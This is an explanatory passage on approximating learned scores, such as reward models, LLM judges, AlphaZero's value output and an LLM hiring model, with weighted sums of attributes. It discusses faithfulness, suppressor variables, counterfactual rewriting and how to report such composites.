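An analyst can often improve faithfulness by describing fewer cases, without adding attributes. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) use "coverage" to mean the region an explanation applies to, and trade it off against complexity and faithfulness. An approximation over a smaller region can be more faithful for the same complexity, or simpler for the same faithfulness. But an explanation that covers only a few cases is not much use. The analyst can fix any two of the three and see what happens to the third, for instance by allowing three attributes, requiring an R² of 0.8 and finding the largest region where that is possible.

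Suppose a reward model's score rises steadily with length up to 300 words, then falls at the same rate up to 600, and all lengths are equally common. A single composite gives length a weight of zero and has an R² of zero. Two composites, one for each side of 300 words, fit perfectly, with a positive weight below 300 and a negative weight above it. Poyiadzi and colleagues found a similar change of sign when they approximated a neural network around one case. One of the approximation's two weights was positive when the region around the case was large and negative when it was small.

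Several local composites are worth having when a flexible model does much better than the single composite and the best weights clearly differ between groups that people can recognise, such as questions about code and requests for stories. If the flexible model does no better, splitting the cases by the same attributes won't help, because those attributes don't contain the missing information. Each group also needs enough cases to fit and test its own weights. With three composites of two attributes each, the reader has to remember six weights and a rule for choosing between them, so a single composite with one added product term may be easier to use.

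The group boundaries should depend on what a reader can know before seeing the score. If an analyst drops the cases with large residuals, the composite will follow the score very closely on the rest, but nobody can tell in advance whether a new case belongs with those that were kept. R² within a narrow group can be low just because its scores are similar, so to compare local composites with a single one, the analyst should pool the local composites' predictions and calculate one R² for all held-out cases.

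*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also describes a compromise that blends local models gradually so that predictions don't jump at a boundary. It recommends reporting the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable and flagging regions where the global model is unreliable. What counts as acceptable depends on how people will use the composite.

### How faithful is faithful enough

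Correlations sound higher than they are for decisions about single cases. If the composite and the score are jointly normal, the correlation determines how much the score still varies among cases with the same composite value. It also determines how often the two put a case on the same side of their medians:

| Correlation | Remaining spread, as a share of the score's standard deviation | Cases on the same side of both medians |
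|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 67% |
| 0.72 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 95% |

Suppose a company's hiring model invites the top half of applicants to an interview. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the composite would give a different decision from the model's for one applicant in ten. The composite is accurate enough to describe what the model generally favours, but not to tell a particular applicant why they were rejected. It also would not be safe to replace the model with the composite without checking the decisions. Agreement can be high but still incomplete for that purpose, as with the jet attributes that ordered 97.1% of pairs the same way as the image network.

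Much lower values can be useful for generating ideas, so Lu and colleagues accept a rank correlation of 0.2. For a safety check, a high average is not enough if the composite misses rare dangerous answers.

Sometimes an existing tool provides a standard. *Petal-X* (2024) describes a way to show patients their risk of heart disease using linear approximations of SCORE2, a pair of established risk models, one for men and one for women. Its designers compared the approximations with the printed SCORE2 charts, which also simplify the models. The approximations had slightly higher rank correlations with the original models than the charts did, so the designers judged them adequate. This is a sensible standard for a replacement, but it assumes that the charts are good enough.

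No such standard exists for claims about how a model works inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists one open problem as deciding what evidence would show that a simplified model has the same mechanisms as the original, since two models can compute the same output in different ways. Even a correlation of 1 between the composite and the score on held-out cases would not show whether changing an attribute would change the score.

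## What the weights do and do not mean

A weight is how much the composite changes when one attribute rises by one standard deviation and the other attributes on the list stay the same. It therefore depends on the model, how much the attribute varies in the sample, and which other attributes are on the list.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every extra word. If length is measured in standard deviations, its weight is 0.4 points in a sample of responses with a standard deviation of 200 words, but 0.1 points in a sample with a standard deviation of 50 words. The model adds the same amount per word in both samples, so it helps to publish the standard deviations along with the weights, so that readers can convert the weights back to points per word.

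Changing the list of attributes can matter more. In the earlier composite of detail, accuracy and politeness, detail has a weight of 0.4. If accuracy were left out, detail's weight would be 0.6, because detail would also stand in for accuracy. For the bank whose score is income minus spending, income has a weight of 0.22 on its own and 2.24 when spending is added.

### Attributes that trade weight

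Near-duplicate attributes, as mentioned earlier, can share out their weight in many ways. Suppose the list includes the number of words and the number of characters in a response, which have a correlation of 0.99. The best composite gives each a weight of 0.4 and has a correlation of 0.80 with the score. Other divisions do almost as well:

| Weight on words | Weight on characters | Correlation with the score |
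|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.798 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.792 |

All four composites rank the responses in nearly the same order, so the weights in a single row don't support conclusions about the separate effects of words and characters. This rules out concluding from the last row that the model gives higher scores for more words and lower scores for more characters, or from the second that characters don't matter.

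The analyst can detect this problem with the bootstrap by refitting the weights on a few hundred redrawn samples. With 400 cases, the weight on words would range from about 0 to 0.8 in 95% of the refits. Whenever it rose, the weight on characters would fall by about the same amount, so the sum of the two would stay between 0.74 and 0.86. The composite therefore supports a claim about length in general, but not one about words as opposed to characters.

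With 40,000 cases, the range for the weight on words would narrow to between 0.36 and 0.44. But that precision relies on small differences between word counts and character counts in this population, and those differences could change in another one, such as responses in a language with longer words.

If a program chose the attributes, it should choose them again in each refit. Near-duplicates then tend to replace each other, so word count and character count might each appear in about half of the lists. An analyst who looked at only one of them would underestimate the importance of length. Resampling also can't show how the weights depend on which attributes are on the list. To check that, the analyst can drop each attribute in turn and see how the other weights change.

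### Suppressors

An attribute can also have a large, stable weight without being related to the score at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example. The score is s, and there are two attributes:

a₁ = s + d

a₂ = d

Here d is a disturbance unrelated to s. The best weights are 1 and −1, because a₁ − a₂ = s exactly. If s and d vary equally, a₁ alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the score and a₂ alone has none, yet adding a₂ raises the composite's correlation to 1. The second attribute is a suppressor, meaning that it gets a weight because it cancels noise in the first.

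Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how an attribute unrelated to a disease could still get a weight in a model that predicts it. Suppose the disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting each patient's blood pressure for their age. Age then gets a weight, and a reader may wrongly take age for a risk factor.

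In a composite, the suppressor may be an attribute that the model ignores. Suppose a reward model responds to how detailed a response is but not to its length. The analyst has a language model rate the detail, and it rates long responses too highly. The best composite will give length a negative weight to correct the ratings. It would look as if the reward model penalised long responses, but the weight comes from the error in measuring detail.

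Extraversion may play a similar role in Lu and colleagues' composite for grades. It probably removes a part of openness that the two traits share and that the score does not reflect.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, warn that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative attribute. With two attributes, this can only happen if the analyst hasn't standardised them. After standardising, the suppressor's weight equals the other weight times the correlation between the two attributes, in absolute value, so it is always smaller. With more attributes, the suppressor can have the largest weight even after standardising. For example, if the score is s + t and the attributes are s + d, t + d and the suppressor d, the best weights are 1, 1 and −2. When s, t and d have equal variance, standardising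 changes these to 1.41, 1.41 and −2, so d's weight is still the largest in absolute value.

Even a short composite can contain suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues point out. In the two-attribute example, dropping either attribute would reduce accuracy.

### Reporting covariances beside the weights

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and others proposed a remedy, which is to look at each attribute's covariance with the weighted sum:

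cov(aⱼ, c) = w₁·cov(aⱼ, a₁) + w₂·cov(aⱼ, a₂) + …

In the example, c equals s, so the covariance of a₁ with c is the variance of s, and the covariance of the suppressor, a₂, with c is zero. The weights describe how to calculate the composite from the attributes, while the covariances describe how each attribute tends to differ between cases with high and low values of the composite.

A composite fitted by least squares has the same covariances with the attributes as the score does, so if the attributes are standardised, the analyst only needs to report each attribute's ordinary correlation with the score. If the analyst chose the weights by rank correlation or with a penalty, the two sets of covariances can differ, and both are worth calculating.

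Gjølbye and colleagues stress that the covariances should use the model's output rather than the true outcome, because covariances with the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

The covariances hide other things. Suppose the list also includes a₃ = s + e, where e is a second disturbance, unrelated to the first and equally large:

| Attribute | Made up of | Weight | Correlation with the score |
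|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | s + d | 1 | 0.71 |
| a₂ | d | −1 | 0 |
| a₃ | s + e | 0 | 0.71 |

The composite needs a₂ and doesn't use a₃, although the correlations make a₂ look useless and a₃ look as important as a₁. Dropping a₂ would lower the best possible correlation with the score from 1 to 0.82. A reader who had only the correlations could not calculate the composite or tell which attributes it needs.

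### The dispute over suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor in a simple classification problem. They compared the results with their own tentative definition, which counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and several other methods gave the suppressor some importance. So did the usual test of an explanation's faithfulness, which removes a feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The covariance method and a plot of the model's average output at each value of the feature gave it none. The methods that gave it none all take account of how the features are correlated in the data.

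This matters for composites because Lu and colleagues use SHAP to shortlist their attributes. An analyst who does the same should expect some suppressors on the list.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended the covariance method to nonlinear models. They fit a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case, then calculate how each attribute varies with that sum among similar cases. They tested this on artificial images in which a few known pixels distinguish the classes and the background noise contains suppressors. Their method consistently highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than the other methods tested. However, any importance given to a suppressor counts as an error in these tests, which favours a method designed to give suppressors none. The method also needs representative training data and enough cases close to the one being explained.

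A suppressor does matter to how the formula works. Without a₂, the composite in the example would be much less accurate, and anyone calculating it needs the weight of −1. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, saying that a developer who wants to remove unused features from a model needs to know every feature it uses, whatever the feature's relation to the outcome. They add that a regulator or a doctor usually has a different question, and that no single explanation can answer all these questions.

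In their example of a hiring model, a weight on a protected attribute such as sex could mean that the model is using sex to predict job performance. It could also mean that the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature, which makes its scores less dependent on sex. The weight alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the correlation between sex and the score helps, because it should be close to zero in the second case.

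Most of the disagreement about what the weights mean disappears if the analyst publishes each attribute's weight and its correlation with the score. A large weight with a correlation near zero suggests that the attribute is a suppressor. If the weight is near zero but the correlation is large, this suggests that the attribute only accompanies another one on the list. When the weight and correlation have opposite signs, readers need an explanation before drawing any conclusion about direction.

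### Changing an attribute

Neither weights nor correlations show what happens when someone changes an attribute. In the suppressor example, raising only the recorded value of a₂ lowers the composite by the same amount. If the disturbance d rises instead, a₁ and a₂ rise together and the composite stays the same.

For text, the obvious experiment is to change only one attribute of a response and score it again. A language model can do the rewriting, but it usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to shorten film reviews, and it also removed stray formatting code. Its rewrites generally had tidier formatting and a slightly more formal tone, which can affect the reward.

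Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. To find the effect of length on a short response, they have GPT-4o lengthen it and then shorten the result again. They compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original:

effect = score of the longer rewrite − score of that rewrite after shortening

A long response is shortened first and then lengthened. GPT-4o has rewritten both versions in each comparison, so the side effects of rewriting should cancel on average.

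In one example from Reber and colleagues, ArmoRM scored a short answer about the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.134, a longer rewrite at 0.174 and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.163. Length appears to add 0.040 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when the two rewrites are compared. Across eight randomly drawn examples that they print from the same dataset, longer answers score on average 0.019 higher with one rewrite and 0.002 higher with two. Eight examples are far too few for an estimate, but their full results also show large differences between the two methods.

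The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The side effects must add to the reward independently of everything else, so tidier formatting must raise the reward as much in a long response as in a short one. The second rewrite must also produce the same kinds of side effects as the first. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimated average effect is then correct, given enough cases.

They tested the method on a sentiment classifier, whose score should hardly depend on length. From about 9,000 film reviews, they built datasets in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive comparison, which subtracts the average score of short reviews from that of long ones, showed a growing effect of length. The estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero. A composite with length as its only attribute would have shown the same false effect as the naive comparison. Adding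 sentiment as a second attribute would have fixed this here, but an analyst often doesn't know which attribute is missing.

They then compared the two methods on well-known reward models:

| Reward model | What double rewriting showed |
|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | A smaller preference for length than the naive comparison suggests |
| NCSOFT's OffsetBias model, built to correct biases in FsfairX | No remaining preference for length, but a penalty for complexity |
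| ArmoRM | Little preference for length and no penalty for complexity |

Reber and colleagues suggest that earlier reports may have overstated FsfairX's preference for length. This doesn't mean such preferences are generally an illusion. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) treats them as a real problem and tries to reduce them by training on rewritten examples that separate length from content.

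Rewriting has its own limits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal rewrites of this kind intractable and approximates them with rewrites from language models. Some attributes also don't apply to some texts. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size". Their method handles only attributes with two values, such as long and short. GPT-4o also didn't see the prompt, which matters little for length but could matter for helpfulness. Careful instructions can prevent some side effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the instruction for making a vague response more precise also requires roughly the same length.

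An analyst can afford to apply the method to every attribute in a composite, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. The result is comparable with the weight rather than the correlation, because the weight and the experiment both hold other things constant. The weight accounts only for the other attributes on the list, while the experiment tries to hold everything else constant. If the composite adds 0.5 points for a long text over a short one, but lengthening a text adds only 0.1, most of the weight probably comes from something that tends to accompany length and is missing from the list.

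The effect of changing an attribute can also depend on the starting point. Shortening a long response may lower the score by more or less than lengthening a short one raises it, so Reber and colleagues also report the two effects separately, whereas a composite has one weight for both.

Plausible explanations often fail this kind of test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest why a reward model preferred one response in a pair to the other. They then added the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the other. An explanation passed if the first response's score rose and the second's fell. Across three reward models, 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed, compared with 38–48% for explainers trained on the results of such tests. About 25% would have passed if the scores had changed at random, so many explanations that sound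 reasonable have little to do with the score. However, the tests used single rewrites, so side effects of the rewriting may have changed some of the results.

### Components inside the model

The same gap between association and effect exists inside reward models. As the first section described, Nadaf found that an internal component's contribution to the score did not predict how much swapping that component's activity between two responses changed the score.

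In one helpfulness pair, a component in Skywork's last layer contributed 5.6 points to the score, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping the activity of a component in the first layer moved the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that later components are partly redundant, so others can compensate when one changes, whereas all later computation depends on the early layers.

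These results concern internal components and not properties of the text, so they don't show that the weights in a composite are wrong.

An analyst who wants to know whether longer text raises the score should change the text itself rather than rely on changing the model's internal features. Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's internal features that corresponds to wordiness, and moving the features along it raised the score. But in three pairs of texts that differed in length, Skywork on average scored the longer version lower, though three pairs are too few to prove much.

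### What to report

A published composite should come with the following:

- the exact score it describes, including any transformation, and the population of cases
- the full list of candidate attributes, how the analyst measured them and how the final ones were chosen
- the weights, with each attribute's standard deviation so that readers can convert them to ordinary units
- each attribute's correlation with the learned score and with the other attributes
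- the range of each weight across resampled data, and how it changes when another attribute leaves the list
- faithfulness on held-out cases, with an interval and any link function needed to reach it
- the measured effect of changing each attribute, or a plain statement that nobody has tested this

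## Three learned scores read this way: a chess engine, AI judges and a hiring model

Psychologists summarised human judgments as weighted sums decades before anyone tried it on neural networks. In 1960 Paul Hoffman proposed fitting a linear model to an expert's ratings, using the information the expert had seen (the cues) as attributes. The weights would show how heavily the ratings depended on each cue. Hoffman called this a paramorphic representation, after minerals that have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. He meant the comparison as a warning that a formula can match someone's judgments closely without describing the thinking behind them.

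In 1970 Lewis Goldberg applied the idea to 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments correlated 0.28 on average with the actual diagnoses. Linear models fitted to the judgments rather than the diagnoses reached 0.31. Goldberg attributed the improvement to consistency, since people get tired and bored while a formula applies the same weights every time. But Dawes later reported that random weights with the right signs reached 0.30 on the same data. The models' accuracy was therefore little evidence that they had found the experts' real weights.

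Researchers have since fitted models of this kind to a chess engine, to AI judges and to a hiring model.

### How AlphaZero values a position

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned the game only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and returns probabilities for the next move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result for the side to move. To choose a move, the program also searches through possible continuations and evaluates many positions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted composites to the value output alone. The composites' weights therefore describe the network's assessment of a position before any search.

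The composite passes through a fixed link function:

v ≈ tanh(w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, and the network also applies it as the last step in calculating the value. Suppose b is zero, a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen has a weight of 1.8. A player one pawn ahead then has a predicted value of 0.20, and a player one queen ahead has 0.95. A second extra queen adds only 0.05, because the game is already almost won.

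McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' 2021 preprint of the same title describes the fitting in more detail. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit on copies of the network saved during its million training steps to see how the weights changed as it learned.

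The first composite has five attributes, which are the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues used only positions where at least one difference was not zero. The weights are per piece instead of per standard deviation, which makes sense because readers already understand a piece as a unit. After 128,000 training steps, the weights divided by the weight of a pawn were close to the conventional values that beginners learn (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), although nobody had programmed these values into AlphaZero.

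The second composite uses six concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. Material adds up the values of the pieces, which vary with the stage of the game, and imbalance gives a score to combinations such as a pair of bishops. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack, and space depends on how many safe squares a side has near the centre. The other two are king safety and threats to pieces. McGrath and colleagues divided each concept's value by its standard deviation.

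At the start of training, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. Imbalance had a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to about zero.

The preprint gives a somewhat different order, in which material comes first, at 16,000 steps, and space emerges late. The 2022 version is probably more reliable because it pools three training runs and reports confidence intervals. However, the step at which a weight becomes significant also depends on the amount of data, so the large increases around 32,000 steps are more informative than the exact starting points.

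Evidence from outside the regression supports the order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely and the one from 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. The later version won all 100 games between them. Kramnik saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

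Some evidence also supports the near-zero weight on imbalance. McGrath and colleagues could predict imbalance from the network's early layers but not from the last layer before the value calculation, which fits with imbalance having no direct role in the value. The weight alone would not have shown this, because imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board, so the weight on material could have included the effect of imbalance.

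The main weakness is that neither version's main text reports how closely the composites follow the value output. The preprint reports an R² above 0.75, but for predicting Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's internal features. This shows that the network contains much of the information in Stockfish's score, but not that six Stockfish concepts account for AlphaZero's value.

In that other task, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to anticipate some of them. This suggests that both composites could miss the effect of an imminent capture. A composite of piece counts, for example, counts a queen at full value even if the opponent is about to take it.

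### Piece values from game results

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had earlier found similar piece values using a different target, the final result of each game. They took positions from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move, and fitted the same five piece differences to the results, again through tanh. They did this for ordinary chess and nine variants, including one in which pawns can also move sideways.

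| Piece | Conventional value | Ordinary chess, from game results | Sideways pawns, from game results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.50 | 5.92 |

These weights measure how strongly having an extra piece is associated with winning in AlphaZero's games. The fit doesn't use the engine's value output, so the weights are not a composite of its score. When pawns become more mobile, all the other pieces are worth fewer pawns, as one would expect.

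The two targets are closely related, because AlphaZero's training pushes the value output towards the expected result of the game. Suppose the value v were exactly the expected result in every position. For any composite prediction g and actual result z, it would then be true that

average of (z − g)² = average of (z − v)² + average of (v − g)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the weights, so fitting the results and fitting the value output would give the same weights on the same positions. We would therefore expect the two studies to find similar weights, as they did, if the value output is roughly right. If the weights had differed, the cause could have been errors in the value output, the different measures of error, or the choice of positions, which came from human games in one study and from AlphaZero's own games in the other.

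### What AI judges weigh

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide which of two responses is better. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues fitted a composite to the choices of each of 21 such judges. The judges ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and each chose between the two responses in 50,013 pairs collected from 17 public sources.

The judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity, empathy and factual accuracy. Every comparison was a separate question, and each judge answered it twice, with the responses in both orders. This took 182.7 million calls to the models. An attribute d is 1 if the judge said both times that response A had more of it, −1 if it said B both times, and 0 otherwise. The composite then gives the probability that the judge prefers A overall:

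P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

This is logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the weights. Cao and colleagues left out of the main analysis the two smallest Qwen models, which chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time when comparing attributes.

In cross-validation, the composites correctly predicted an average of 82.2% of a judge's choices, ranging from 71.8% to 87.0% across judges. Two judges made the same choice about 77% of the time, on a slightly different set of pairs. So a weighted sum of a judge's own attribute ratings predicts its choices somewhat better than another judge's choices do.

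The remaining 18% is harder to interpret. Each judge saw the pair in only one order when making its overall choice, and Cao and colleagues did not repeat the question, so some of the errors could come from chance or from the judge's preference for a position. Others could come from missing attributes or from a weighted sum being too simple, but Cao and colleagues did not fit a more flexible model to the same choices.

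### Are the judges' weights real?

To check whether the weights were reproducible, Cao and colleagues split the data in half, fitted each judge's weights separately on each half and correlated the two sets. The correlations ranged from 0.837 to 0.973. They then applied a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), to estimate the reliability of weights fitted to all the data, which gave 0.911 to 0.986.

Weights from different judges had an average correlation of 0.609. To see how much of the disagreement was noise, Cao and colleagues simulated judges that all had the same true weights. The fitted weights then had an average correlation of 0.944, so most of the differences between the real judges are probably not noise. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

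The high reliability depends on having about 50,000 pairs. Within single sources of 617 to 4,481 pairs, the split-half reliability of the weights ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, so an analyst with a few thousand pairs is unlikely to recover 87 weights this well. Even when the weights are reliable overall, some may lack a clear meaning because the list includes closely related attributes, such as depth, explanatory depth and detail level.

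Each judge supplied its own attribute ratings, and a judge that prefers a response might rate it as more correct for that reason. The weight on correctness would then partly reflect the overall choice, and the composite would seem to explain more than it does. Cao and colleagues repeated the fits with one shared set of ratings, the majority view of the judges on each attribute. Accuracy was almost the same, at 82.0%, and the average correlation between judges' weights was 0.575, so the differences in weights are unlikely to come only from each judge using its own ratings. The majority ratings could still be biased if most judges preferred the same response.

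Across the dataset, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. In one pair of responses about home workouts, 8 judges preferred response A and 11 preferred B, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who rated insightfulness consistently found A more insightful. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often disagree more about which attributes matter than about what each response is like.

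The gap between agreement on attributes and agreement on overall choices disappeared when the analysis used only the first answer to each attribute question and did not require consistency. Agreement was then 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall choices. Agreement was also much lower on attributes that come close to an overall verdict. Among judges who chose different winners, including the two smallest models, it was 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 91.5% for harmfulness. This pattern could arise because judges disagree about the facts of a response or because their attribute ratings follow their overall preference.

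In another test, Cao and colleagues replaced either each judge's ratings or its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy in predicting the judge's choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9% with the new ratings and to 79.9% with the new weights. They warn that the two changes differ in size and kind, so the result can't show which matters more. It does show that the differences in ratings are not negligible.

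They say the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, which is essentially Hoffman's point from 1960. A judge might not add up anything like these 87 comparisons when it makes an overall choice.

### Weights for a different target

Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to reference labels, which record the response that people, another AI or a benchmark had marked as better. These weights show how to combine a judge's ratings to predict the reference labels. They don't explain the judge's own verdicts, whereas weights fitted to the judge's choices summarise which attributes go with its preferences.

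They fitted these weights separately for each source, using 75% of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. The judges' own verdicts matched the labels 66.48% of the time on average. The reweighted ratings matched them 71.97% of the time, and all 21 judges improved. For four judges, they also compared shorter lists. The table gives agreement with the reference labels:

| Judge | Judge's own verdict | 6 attributes | 12 attributes | 87 attributes |
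|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 68.58% | 69.15% | 69.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 70.94% | 71.25% | 71.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.26% | 74.21% | 74.29% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 70.69% | 71.59% | 72.04% |

Six attributes deliver between 70% and 87% of the improvement from all 87 attributes, though the six can differ for each of the 17 sources. Cao and colleagues chose them by the size of their weights in the full fit, which can miss an important quality if its weight is split among several similar attributes. These fits had a different target from a judge's own choices, so the table doesn't show how many attributes are needed to match those choices.

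The labels differ greatly between datasets. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. A single set of weights for "good responses" would average over these opposite patterns.

Cao and colleagues also added the six attributes to the judge's instructions as criteria. All four judges then matched the reference labels more often, but a weighted sum of their original attribute ratings predicted their new choices less well. The sum's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 74.2% for Qwen3.5-4B.

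### A hiring model tested on designed profiles

The chess positions and most of the response pairs already existed, so the researchers could not control how the attributes were correlated. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* by writing the cases themselves. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and studied how Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rates candidates.

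They created 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining values of each attribute, such as 1, 5 or 9 years of experience and a daily rate between €300 and €500. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired every profile with 16 project descriptions, which gave 172,800 combinations. Gemini rated the probability of being hired for each combination from 0 to 10. They repeated this three times and averaged the ratings. Only 2.48% of the combinations got ratings that differed between runs.

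Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the values, but the values they list would give 21,600 profiles, twice the number they report. The list may contain a mistake, or one attribute may not have varied separately from the others.

They then fitted a weighted sum by least squares. Each weight is the change in points compared with a reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation on the platform and a perfect match to the project:

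| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Only one past project | −0.56 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
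| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so lacking experience lowers a candidate's score by more than one and a half standard deviations. Daily rates both above and below the client's €400 also lower the score. Hoffmann and colleagues could detect this because they gave each rate its own weight instead of using a single weight for the rate in euros.

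The weighted sum had an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for a random forest given the same attributes. Both figures come from the cases used for fitting, but with so many cases and so few weights, overfitting is unlikely to have raised the 0.90 much. Hoffmann and colleagues say Gemini behaves here "as if" it applied a weighted sum, without assuming that it actually calculates one.

### Why designed profiles help

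In real profiles, experienced developers also tend to charge more and have better reputations. In a full factorial design, the attributes have no correlation with each other, so each equation for the best weights reduces to

wⱼ = cov(aⱼ, s) / var(aⱼ)

Removing one attribute from the list therefore leaves the other weights unchanged, and the problems with near-duplicates and suppressors don't arise. For an attribute with two values, the weight is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

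The weights also have a causal meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues chose what each profile contained, so a difference in average scores shows how changing one part of the profile affects Gemini's rating. Rewriting existing texts has the same aim, but designed profiles avoid the side effects of a language model's rewriting. They require attributes that researchers can set independently, which would be difficult for qualities such as insightfulness.

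However, the cases are artificial. A third of the profiles have too little experience, which might be much rarer among real candidates for the same project. Experience alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in the scores, calculated from the published weights and the scores' standard deviation. If almost every candidate had enough experience, the scores would vary much less, and the same weights could have a considerably lower R².

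An average effect can also hide differences between groups. With everything else at the reference level, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But the penalty for lacking experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names, which helps explain why the name's average effect was almost zero. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Gemini applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. This conclusion seems too strong for the main experiment, since 0.071 points is only about 3% of the penalty for lacking experience.

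When Gemini had to rank three candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, and names had more influence than in individual scoring. In a second experiment with writers of search-optimised web content, female names led to significantly lower scores on average. The R² in that experiment was still 0.865. The near-zero weight on female names in the table therefore applies to software developers scored one at a time, and does not show that Gemini treats men and women equally in hiring.

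### Comparing the three cases

| | AlphaZero | AI judges | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the composite predicts | Expected result of a game | Choice between two responses | Score from 0 to 10 |
| Source of the attributes | Calculated from the position | Rated by each judge | Set by the researchers |
| Cases | Positions from human games | Existing pairs of responses | Designed profiles |
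| Reported fit | None in the main text | 82.2% of choices, cross-validated | R² of 0.90 on the fitting cases |

The chess study gives good evidence that material gained influence before king safety and mobility did, because the weights agree with Kramnik's reading of the games. Without a measure of fit, we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's value these concepts explain. A small error would mean that the program mostly relies on concepts chess players have named, but if the error is large, it could also be using knowledge that nobody has named.

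For the judges, the comparison between models is more convincing than any single weight. All the judges saw the same pairs, and their weights still differed when Cao and colleagues used the same set of ratings for every judge. A developer could reasonably conclude that switching judges will change which qualities are favoured. Concluding that a particular judge rewards empathy would be riskier, because adding empathy to a response might not change that judge's choice.

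Only the hiring study measured what happens when an attribute changes. It covered one model, one main type of job and a fixed profile format, and the ranking experiment shows how easily the weights shift when the task changes.

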